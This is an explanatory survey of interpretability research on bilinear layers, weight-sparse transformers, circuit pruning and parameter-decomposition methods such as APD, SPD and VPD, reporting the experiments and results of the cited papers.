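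Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and Pearce and colleagues report that keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of models trained from different random seeds had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so they aren't specific to one training run. Overfitting could also be seen in the eigenvectors. Models trained on clean images relied on stray pixels near the edge, while models trained on images with added noise had eigenvectors that looked more like digits.

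Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The classifier must label an image "true" if it resembles a hidden target, or the target with light and dark reversed. In a bilinear model trained on this task, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector showed the target. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset and a hint to solve the original challenge, but they had to interpret a conventional network, on which the eigenvector method doesn't work.

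The researchers also used the eigenvectors to attack the digit classifier. For one of a digit's ten largest positive eigenvectors, they calculated a mask whose dot product is 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. This required no training or forward passes. Adding the mask to images reduced accuracy much more than adding a version with its pixels shuffled, and the model often chose the intended digit. On a model trained without noise, even masks confined to the outer pixels worked. Fewer than 1% of the images use those pixels, so ordinary test images would seldom reveal this weakness.

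### Bilinear layers in language models

Inside a language model, the inputs and outputs of a bilinear layer have no labels. Pearce and colleagues labeled them with features from sparse autoencoders trained on the layer's inputs and outputs, so this part of their work needs data. If $f_b$ and $f_c$ are the directions of two input features and $S$ is the matrix for an output feature, then $f_b^TSf_c$ measures how strongly the pair drives that output feature. It is like a virtual weight, except that it passes through the MLP and connects three features instead of two.

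Their main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. In a passage about something dangerous, the word "not" makes words such as "safe" likely to come next. One output feature promotes such words, and the interaction matrix shows that a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature activate it together but have little effect alone. Two eigenvalues stand out, at 0.62 and $-0.66$, so this is nearly the AND gate from the example above. When the output feature is active, values computed from these two eigenvectors alone correlate with its activation at 0.76.

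The researchers picked this circuit by hand, but they also tested many features in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector's output had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation, again counting only inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. However, how simple an interaction matrix looks depends on how well the autoencoder was trained, as well as on the model. In one test, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

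### The cost of bilinear layers, and extensions to whole networks

Using bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared them with SwiGLU, the gated MLP in many current language models, in small models trained on the same stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed about 6% less data to reach the same loss. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336 respectively. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear MLPs lag behind in some settings. It proposes a different activation function and reports that this function performs as well as SwiGLU while preserving the structure of the weights.

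Attention also contains a nonlinearity, the softmax. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes bilinear attention, which replaces the softmax with the elementwise product of two linear attention patterns. Each pattern multiplies a query by a key, so it is quadratic in the stream vectors. Multiplying the two patterns together and then by the value vectors gives a polynomial of degree five. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that, among language models with 500 million parameters, the version with both changes needed about 4% more data to match the loss of the usual architecture. Because of caveats in the comparison, the paper's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

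If every layer is a polynomial, we can in principle write the whole network as one tensor, a table of numbers with more than two indices. But the tensor soon becomes too large. With 512 stream dimensions, the tensor for one bilinear layer has $512^3$ entries, or about 134 million, and the tensor for two in a row has $512^5$, or about 35 trillion. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* therefore keeps the tensor as a tree of smaller ones and uses this tree to measure how similar two networks are from their weights alone. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) similarly stacks multilinear layers into an architecture called $\chi$-net and reports competitive accuracy. These designs allow exact calculations across many layers, but a similarity score doesn't explain what either network computes, and the eigenvectors above describe only one layer at a time.

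### Training with most weights at zero

Weight-sparse transformers keep the usual nonlinearities but have far fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads or writes. The models were wide relative to their number of nonzero weights, which leaves more room to give each concept its own neuron.

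Sparsity removes the freedom to rotate the residual stream. Suppose a neuron takes input from only the first of two coordinates, with weights $(1,0)$. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the weights to about $(0.71,0.71)$, doubling the number of nonzero entries. Rotating the whole stream would similarly fill the sparse matrices with nonzero entries. Keeping only the largest activations also depends on the coordinates, so a rotation would usually change what the model computes. The remaining freedom is mostly to reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. We can therefore read individual weights directly, although each coordinate may not represent a single concept.

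### Extracting circuits by pruning

To find the parts of a model that perform a particular task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or removes each node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a coordinate that a layer reads or writes. The training balances performance on the task against the number of nodes kept. Removed nodes are held at their average activation on the training data. The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form the circuit.

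At the same task performance, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with similar training loss. These circuits are sufficient for the tasks, in that they perform well with everything else frozen. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they are necessary by removing only the circuit from the full model, which severely damaged performance.

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections:

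1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so somebody might have found it from the weights without choosing the task first. A circuit that counts nested brackets would be harder to find this way because its six main channels have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day.

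In the bracket circuit, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head closes two brackets instead of one if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted from this that in a very long list the average would drop and the model would close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the prediction was about behaviour outside the task used to find the circuit.

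### Whether pruned circuits match the model

A pruned circuit can perform a task in a way the original model doesn't. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

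Drori also found circuits that worked differently from the full model. In one, a head paid equal attention to every token, while in the full model it attended strongly to the name. In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two names in a sentence. During pruning, the names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found circuits that almost always failed on those sentences.

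Some of this may be due to Drori's choice to set removed nodes to zero. Drori acknowledges that freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might give more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training. They also show that sufficiency is a weak test, because a search over many nodes can find a combination that gives the right answers through a different computation from the full model's. A commenter on Drori's post suggests removing random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes instead, which is how researchers test the components found by parameter decomposition.

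### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it doesn't show what a weight does outside that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single MLP weights across all the text a model handles. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 short Python functions that might describe those places. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

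They tested each description by removing the weight everywhere, then restoring it only on the tokens where it should matter according to the description. Recovery is the fraction of the loss increase that this reverses. The inverse is the fraction reversed by restoring the weight only on the other tokens. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it on the described tokens leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only on the other tokens leaves a rise of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight passes if its best description has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

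The two tests overlap more than they may seem to. If the effects at different positions are additive, recovery and inverse always sum to 1, and in the published examples they nearly do. The main protection against overly broad descriptions is therefore the loose limit of half the tokens.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight's average score over ten new text samples had to be clearly above both the pass mark and chance.

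| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, in line with the single test on new text. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but sparse models always had higher pass rates than dense ones.

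Pass rates depend strongly on how much removing a weight changes the loss. Among sparse-model weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001, roughly a quarter passed the strictest test. Changes below 0.000001 are too small to distinguish from numerical noise. Dense models had very few weights with large effects, which makes their weights harder to test as well as to explain. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better than dense ones among weights with effects of similar size.

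Most successful descriptions mention only one or two neighbouring tokens, but some weights need more context. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best description limited to the current token scored $-0.98$, while one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Other weights may fail because a short Python function can't express a concept such as "this word refers to a person". Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

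### What carries over to ordinary models

Sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest when multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends the approach as a simple way to rule out interference weights, but calls its inefficiency "terrible".

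Sparse models may therefore be valuable for what they reveal about dense ones. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the pair so that a calculation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. They then changed the single channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit had a weaker effect in another task that involved predicting a colon or a new line.

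The researchers call these results preliminary, and they chose both channels by hand. The edits show that the bridge found directions that affect the dense model's answer, as a sparse autoencoder might also do, but they don't show that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps as the sparse model. The bracket mistake that both kinds of model make is better evidence of a shared mechanism, though two different mechanisms could fail in the same way.

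Dense models may also be easier to read than their weights suggest. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. This result concerns which neurons are active and matter for a given prompt, so it does not contradict the finding that almost none of a dense model's individual weights have a short explanation.

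Bilinear layers face a different obstacle, since most existing models have a nonlinear function in their gates. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that layers with nonlinear gates have no interaction tensor and concludes that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues instead tried converting TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The gate in SwiGLU uses the function $z\cdot\text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$, which becomes linear when $\beta=0$, so they gradually lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 while fine-tuning the model on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that kept its nonlinear gates and was given the same extra training. Conversion thus looks feasible with a modest increase in loss, but the resulting weights describe the converted model, and Pearce and colleagues did not test whether it computes its answers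 in the same way as the original.

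## Splitting parameters by their effect on the output

Most existing networks are neither sparse nor bilinear, and converting one produces a different network. Parameter decomposition instead splits the original network's weights into parts. Like singular value decomposition, it writes the weights as a sum, but it chooses the parts by how removing some of them changes the output.

### The aims of parameter decomposition

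*Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes three aims for splitting a network's parameters into parts. The parts should add up to the original parameters (faithfulness). A few of them should be enough to reproduce the output on any one input (minimality). Each part should use low-rank matrices in few layers (simplicity). Splitting the parameters by neuron is faithful but far from minimal, because most neurons take part in many unrelated calculations.

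A part may extend over several layers. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a dozen neurons across three layers. If we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the part that stores this fact is a vector of the same length. Removing it should change the output only on text that uses the fact.

The aims come from the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest description of the data. Suppose a network has 1,024 rank-one parts, and recording how strongly a part affects the output takes 8 bits. Recording every part's strength takes 8,192 bits per input. If only five parts matter for an input, we can list each one's index (10 bits) and strength (8 bits), which takes 90 bits. Two parts that always act together take fewer bits to list as one, since a single index then identifies both.

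### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The same paper introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Let $\theta$ be the vector of all the network's weights. APD trains a set of components $P_1,\dots,P_C$, each as long as $\theta$. Each training step works as follows:

1. APD runs the original network on some inputs and calculates the gradient of each output $f_o$ with respect to the weights. It uses these gradients to estimate how much each component matters on input $x$:
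$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\text{mean}_o\big[(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c)^2\big]}.$$
2. It keeps the components with the largest values of $A_c$, adds them up and runs the network with only these weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this output and the original one. In some experiments, it also compares hidden activations.
3. It adds a faithfulness loss, the mean squared difference between $\theta$ and the sum of all the components.
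4. It adds a simplicity loss. For each active component, this is the sum of $\sigma^p$ over the singular values $\sigma$ of its matrices, with $p$ between 0 and 1.

The simplicity loss is a proxy for rank, which gradient descent can't minimize directly. With $p=\frac12$, the loss is 2 for a matrix with two singular values of 1, but only about 1.19 for a matrix of the same Frobenius norm whose only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt2$.

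A few components can reproduce a network's output without describing the network. Suppose the first 99 components are small networks trained separately, each for one task, and the last is $\theta$ minus their sum. The components add up to $\theta$ exactly, and one is enough for each task, but they may have nothing to do with how the original network works. To rule this out, the paper requires that we can remove the unneeded components completely or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. This decomposition fails because adding half of the last component to one of the small networks would disrupt it.

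This requirement also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. It is an open question whether this holds in real networks. It fails in a simple case described by Olah and colleagues, where a single weight doubles two features at once.

APD can't test every combination, so it relies on the gradient estimates, which are sometimes badly wrong. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by $wx=10$, so the first token gets 99.995%. Setting $w$ to zero would lower this to 50%. But the softmax is almost flat at this point, so the gradient estimate of this drop is only about 0.05 percentage points.

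APD also uses a lot of memory, because each component takes as much as the whole network. The researcher has to choose in advance how many components to keep for each batch of inputs, and the results are very sensitive to this number.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published a replacement in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

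$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_cv_c^T.$$

For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, an APD component can contain a million numbers, while a subcomponent needs only 2,000. The number of subcomponents, $C$, can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

SPD replaces the gradient estimates with a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how far we can shrink a subcomponent on input $x$ without changing the output. If $g_c(x)=0.3$, we should be able to multiply the subcomponent by any number from 0.3 to 1. Measuring this directly would take too many runs of the model, so SPD trains a very small MLP for each subcomponent to predict it from $v_c\cdot a$, where $a$ is the input to the matrix.

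At each training step, SPD draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and replaces $W$ with

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^T,\qquad m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)r_c.$$

SPD then runs the network with the new matrices and compares the output with the original. A second version replaces one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. SPD keeps the faithfulness loss and adds a penalty on the causal importances, $\beta\sum_c g_c(x)^p$. The penalty lowers the importances, so the random numbers can shrink the subcomponents further. When an important subcomponent shrinks too far, the output changes and training raises its importance again.

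Multiplying the subcomponents by random numbers exposes those that cancel each other. Suppose a decomposition contains the subcomponents $5uv^T$ and $-5uv^T$. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all the unneeded subcomponents at once would miss the problem. Multiplying them by 0.8 and 0.3 leaves $2.5uv^T$, which will usually change the output. But random sampling covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of multipliers in a large network, so later methods search for the most damaging ones.

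SPD repairs several faults of APD:

- Subcomponents take much less memory than full components.
- The researcher no longer has to fix the number of active parts. The strength $\beta$ of the penalty still needs choosing, but the results are less sensitive to it.
- Every subcomponent can receive a training signal on almost every input. In APD, only the selected components did, so a component that APD had wrongly left out was hard to correct.
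- SPD tests the effect of removing parts directly, which avoids the errors of gradient estimates.
- SPD doesn't penalize the size of the weights. APD's simplicity loss shrank components even when they pointed in the right direction, and other components had to make up the difference.

However, each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, while an APD component can span several. Finding a mechanism that spans several matrices or has a higher rank therefore requires grouping the subcomponents that are active on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues had no general algorithm for this, though the right groups were obvious in their toy models.

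### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

Both methods started with the toy model of superposition, where each column of a matrix $W$ stores one feature, and $W^T$ and a ReLU recover it. When only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's column, because the ReLU removes the small interference from the others. Each expected part is therefore a rank-one matrix with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. A model with five features in two dimensions should have five parts.

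The table compares the learned parts with the true columns. A cosine of 1 means that a part points in exactly the right direction, and a length ratio of 1 means that it has the right length.

| Toy model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

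Both methods find the right directions, but APD's parts are 6% to 11% too short. APD also needed a special adjustment to work on the smaller model. SPD started with 20 subcomponents on that model, and 15 of them shrank to almost nothing.

A harder test is a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. It has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, and it learns to output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$, with few inputs active at a time. The network spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions, so no set of neurons isolates a single function.

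APD found components that each calculated one of the 100 functions, though some also partly calculated a second. To check the components, the researchers removed half of them at random but kept those that the current input needed, and the output changed only slightly. When they removed the needed ones as well, the error was much larger.

SPD split the matrix that reads into the neurons, $W_{\text{in}}$, into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, and these matched the original weights more closely. APD also split the matrix that writes back to the residual stream, $W_{\text{out}}$, into about 100 parts, one for each function. But SPD found 50 subcomponents in $W_{\text{out}}$ that were active together on every input, which suggests that the whole matrix acts as a single mechanism.

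Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's answer was wrong because of a poor choice of how many components to keep. But they weren't sure beforehand what the right answer for $W_{\text{out}}$ was, so this part of the test has no independent answer to check against. SPD's result also depends on its settings. With a much stronger penalty on causal importance, SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 parts too. Many causal importances then fell well below 1 and the outputs matched less well, which is a reason to reject that setting.

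The researchers also spread the neurons over several layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD still found components for single functions, but more of them mixed two functions than before. SPD found subcomponents for each function in both layers and also worked on a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers. APD struggled with networks of more than two layers. SPD's results on these deeper networks varied with the random seed, even though the networks are tiny.

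### Can a matrix have more parts than its rank?

In the toy model of superposition, SPD splits a matrix of rank 2 into five parts. It can do this because each input feature has its own coordinate, so an input with only one feature is perpendicular to the read directions of the other four parts. In the middle of a network, the features that reach a matrix may not have their own coordinates. For example, if we insert a 2-by-2 identity matrix between $W$ and $W^T$, all five features pass through it, and we might expect a good method to find a part for each one.

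The $2\times 2$ identity matrix can't be split into five rank-one parts that each pass on one feature direction by itself. If the part $uv^T$ passes on a feature direction $w$ by itself, then $u(v\cdot w)=w$, so $u=w/(v\cdot w)$ and $v\cdot u=1$. The dot product $v\cdot u$ is also the trace of $uv^T$, the sum of its diagonal entries, so five such parts would have a total trace of 5. The identity matrix has a trace of 2, so the parts can't add up to it. The same argument extends to other linear maps, and it shows that $W_{\text{out}}$, which has rank 50, can't be split into 100 rank-one parts that each handle one function exactly. This supports SPD's answer for that matrix.

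*Interpretability in Parameter Space* treats it as an advantage that parameter decomposition can't separate features that share a linear map, though one could object that this makes the method too coarse. The network applies one operation to all five features, so the shortest accurate description has one part. A transcoder trained on the same layer could keep adding features to make its description sparser, even though the layer's computation hasn't changed. A parameter decomposition can't keep splitting this way, because its parts have to add up to the original weights. On this view, the parts are steps in the network's algorithm rather than properties of its input.

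Bushnaq and colleagues tested the claim by training toy models with the identity matrix inserted. SPD still found one part for each column of $W$. It split the identity matrix into two subcomponents in the smaller model and ten in the larger, matching its rank in both cases. APD failed on these models.

The answer seems right if the goal is to describe what the network does to its input. But the two subcomponents of the identity matrix have no individual meaning, like singular vectors with equal singular values. Someone who wants to know which features pass through a linear map needs another method.

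### Ablation and symmetries

The effects of removing parts survive the symmetries described earlier. Suppose we replace every residual stream vector $x$ with $Px$, so that a matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $WP^{-1}$. If we transform a masked matrix in the same way, we get

$$\Big(\sum_cm_c\,u_cv_c^T\Big)P^{-1}=\sum_cm_c\,u_c\big(P^{-T}v_c\big)^T.$$

Each part changes along with its matrix, and the masks $m_c$ stay the same. In matrices that write to the stream, $u_c$ becomes $Pu_c$. The masked network gives the same output in the new coordinates as in the old ones, because $WP^{-1}Px=Wx$ for any matrix $W$, including one with parts missing. The same reasoning applies to changes of basis inside attention heads and to the reordering and rescaling of ReLU neurons.

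The number SPD uses to predict causal importance is also unaffected, since $(P^{-T}v_c)\cdot(Pa)=v_c\cdot a$. APD's gradient estimates are unaffected too, because the changes to the gradient and the component cancel in their dot product.

APD's simplicity loss depends on the coordinates. Consider a component that uses one ReLU neuron and has a singular value of 1 in both the input and output matrices. With $p=\frac12$, its penalty is $1+1=2$. If we multiply the neuron's input weights by 100 and divide its output weights by 100, the function stays the same but the penalty becomes $10+0.1=10.1$. APD may therefore select different components for two networks that compute the same function. The penalty is a proxy for rank, which also depends on how a network arranges its calculation. As the APD paper acknowledges, the same calculation can have a higher total rank when it is spread over several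 layers.

SPD has no such penalty, but its training still depends partly on the coordinates. The faithfulness loss uses squared differences to measure errors in the weights, so a change of scale affects which errors count most, unless the parts add up exactly to the original weights. The Adam optimizer also depends on the coordinates. By the symmetry argument, a given decomposition passes or fails the same ablation tests in any coordinates, but training may find different decompositions in different coordinates.

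Symmetries that depend on particular weights are also an exception. For example, a ReLU neuron that never activates can have any output weights without changing the network's output, but those weights affect the output if removing some parts makes the neuron activate.

### Methods based on gradients and curvature

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes gradients instead of weights. Its method, L3D, measures the difference between the network's output on one input and its output on a second, randomly chosen input. It then calculates the gradient $q$ of this difference with respect to the weights, which shows how to change the weights to move the first output towards or away from the second.

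L3D learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space and tries to rebuild each gradient from a few of them. A matrix $V_{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one coefficient for each direction, $\Lambda$ keeps the largest coefficients, and $V_{\text{out}}$ contains the directions. Training minimizes the relative error

$$\frac{\|q-V_{\text{out}}\Lambda V_{\text{in}}q\|}{\|q\|}.$$

These directions show how the network's behaviour would respond to small changes in its weights. They don't have to add up to the original weights, whereas APD and SPD try to find components that do.

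In the toy model of superposition, L3D found the five expected directions with an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. In a second toy model, each of ten inputs contributed to ten outputs through five hidden dimensions. The error was 6.4%, and the learned directions closely matched the true contributions ($r^2=0.92$). L3D also identified groups of inputs that were always active together.

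A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights, so the researchers tested larger ones. They trained a network with four hidden layers to square each of its five inputs, then moved its weights a long way along one learned direction. This mostly affected the corresponding output. The error in rebuilding the gradients was 32%, but a low error was impossible because the settings allowed less than one direction per input on average.

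Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories, using 100 directions. One direction mattered most after "Thank", where the next word should be "you". Another was active after "Once upon". They say most directions had a recognizable role, but they judged this by reading examples, and the reconstruction error was 40%. In an image classifier, the reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but many directions were harder to interpret and 40% were never used.

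In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) try to separate the weights that recite memorized training text from those that many inputs share. They use curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had linked memorized examples to high curvature, but each of those examples has its own sharp direction, so the memorizing directions are the flatter ones when curvature is averaged over many examples. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 1,000 and zero for the rest has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1.

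To estimate this average, Merullo and colleagues run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each MLP matrix $W$, they find the eigenvectors $v_j$ of the average of $aa^T$, where $a$ is the input to the matrix, and the eigenvectors $u_i$ of the corresponding average for the gradients at its output. They then write the matrix as

$$W=\sum_{i,j}(u_i^TWv_j)\,u_iv_j^T.$$

The estimated curvature along $u_iv_j^T$ is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, the product of the eigenvalues for $u_i$ and $v_j$. The method edits the model by keeping the terms with the highest curvature and deleting the rest.

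The researchers compared memorized text with ordinary text in a language model with 7 billion parameters. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. Singular vectors didn't show such an orderly pattern. Deleting the flat directions suppressed recitation of memorized passages, including ones the researchers hadn't targeted. Compared with an earlier method that trains on examples of what to forget, it removed far more untargeted memorized text and did less damage to the model's general predictions.

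The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or at answering questions when the facts were in the prompt. Performance fell most on tasks whose text strongly activated the deleted directions. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on narrow, specialized directions, even when the model hasn't memorized the particular question. This would explain the pattern, but the method separates only broad kinds of processing and doesn't isolate the mechanism for any one fact or sum.

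Both methods depend on the coordinates used for the weights. L3D measures errors by the length of a gradient, and the curvature method requires perpendicular eigenvectors. Rescaling neurons changes lengths and angles, so it can change the parts that either method finds.

### Extending SPD to transformers

Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to attention in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). In the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" is more relevant to "manager" than the first. An MLP that sees only the current token's embedding would have to give both occurrences the same causal importance. They therefore added a small attention layer that lets the importance at one position depend on the rest of the text.

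They first trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on a task that requires an induction head. A special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. SPD recovered the expected two steps. The query, key and value matrices of the first head each needed one subcomponent, as did the query and key matrices of the second. The second head's value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time. This makes sense because the matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which takes more than one direction.

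The first head matches a token's key with the position that comes next. Removing position information from the query reduced attention to the special token from 1.0 to 0.09, which supports this account. With only the important subcomponents active, the model's final output was almost the same as the original's, but the first head's attention patterns differed noticeably. The training loss covered only the final prediction, so the differences may lie at positions that don't affect the answer.

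Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, a decomposition can match the model's output with a new calculation in parts of the network that the sentences don't use, such as writing "golf" directly into the residual stream in the last layer. To prevent this, they replaced the weights in only a random subset of layers at a time. A new calculation in one layer then has to work alongside original weights in other layers, and sometimes its own layer isn't replaced.

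The two sentences needed 96 subcomponents in total. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". To test them, the researchers went back to the original weights and removed the connection between each subcomponent's read direction $v$ and write direction $u$, both scaled to length 1:

$$W\;\rightarrow\;W-(u^TWv)\,uv^T.$$

Each edit sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport for its athlete, with little effect on the other sentence or on a set of 100 facts. For Bryant, the edit worked best when it covered both the first name and the surname. After the edit for Woods, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with his name, so the edit affected only the link from athlete to sport.

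The edit changes the original network, so these connections can't be an artifact of the decomposition. It is less clear that they store the facts. The researchers note that an edit can change a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. They also couldn't test the first MLP layer by removing it, because that destroys the whole model. The subcomponent for "Woods" might also carry other information about the name that wouldn't show up in two sentences about sport.

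## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model

Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried to decompose whole language models on ordinary text, they found that SPD's random ablations missed serious faults. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds ablations chosen to do the most damage and a penalty on how often a subcomponent is needed. They abbreviate it to VPD because an earlier method was already called APD.

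### Why unneeded parts must be removable in every combination

Like APD and SPD, VPD requires that we can remove the unneeded components in any combination, fully or partly. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate why with an extreme case, a lookup table. Each training input $x$ has its own component $\theta_x$, a set of weights chosen to give the right output on $x$, and only that component counts as needed on $x$. A last component, which no input needs, brings the sum of all the components to the original weights. We could build this table without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on new inputs.

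Removing all the unneeded components at once leaves only $\theta_x$, so the test detects no error. But if another component $\theta_y$ stays, the network runs on $\theta_x+\theta_y$, the sum of two unrelated sets of weights, and its output will usually be wrong.

The requirement also lets us combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the set of parts needed on input $x_1$, and $S_2$ the set needed on $x_2$. Adding parts that an input doesn't need should make no difference, so

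$$f(x_1|S_1)\approx f(x_1|S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2|S_2)\approx f(x_2|S_1\cup S_2).$$

One set of parts then accounts for both inputs. In principle, we could extend this explanation from single inputs to a behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model.

### Ablations chosen to do damage

SPD tests this requirement by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between its causal importance $g_c$ and 1. Random sampling can miss the worst cases. Suppose 1,000 unneeded subcomponents affect one logit, half adding 0.01 each and half subtracting 0.01 each. With random multipliers, the logit typically changes by about 0.09. Keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones raises it by 5, but random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

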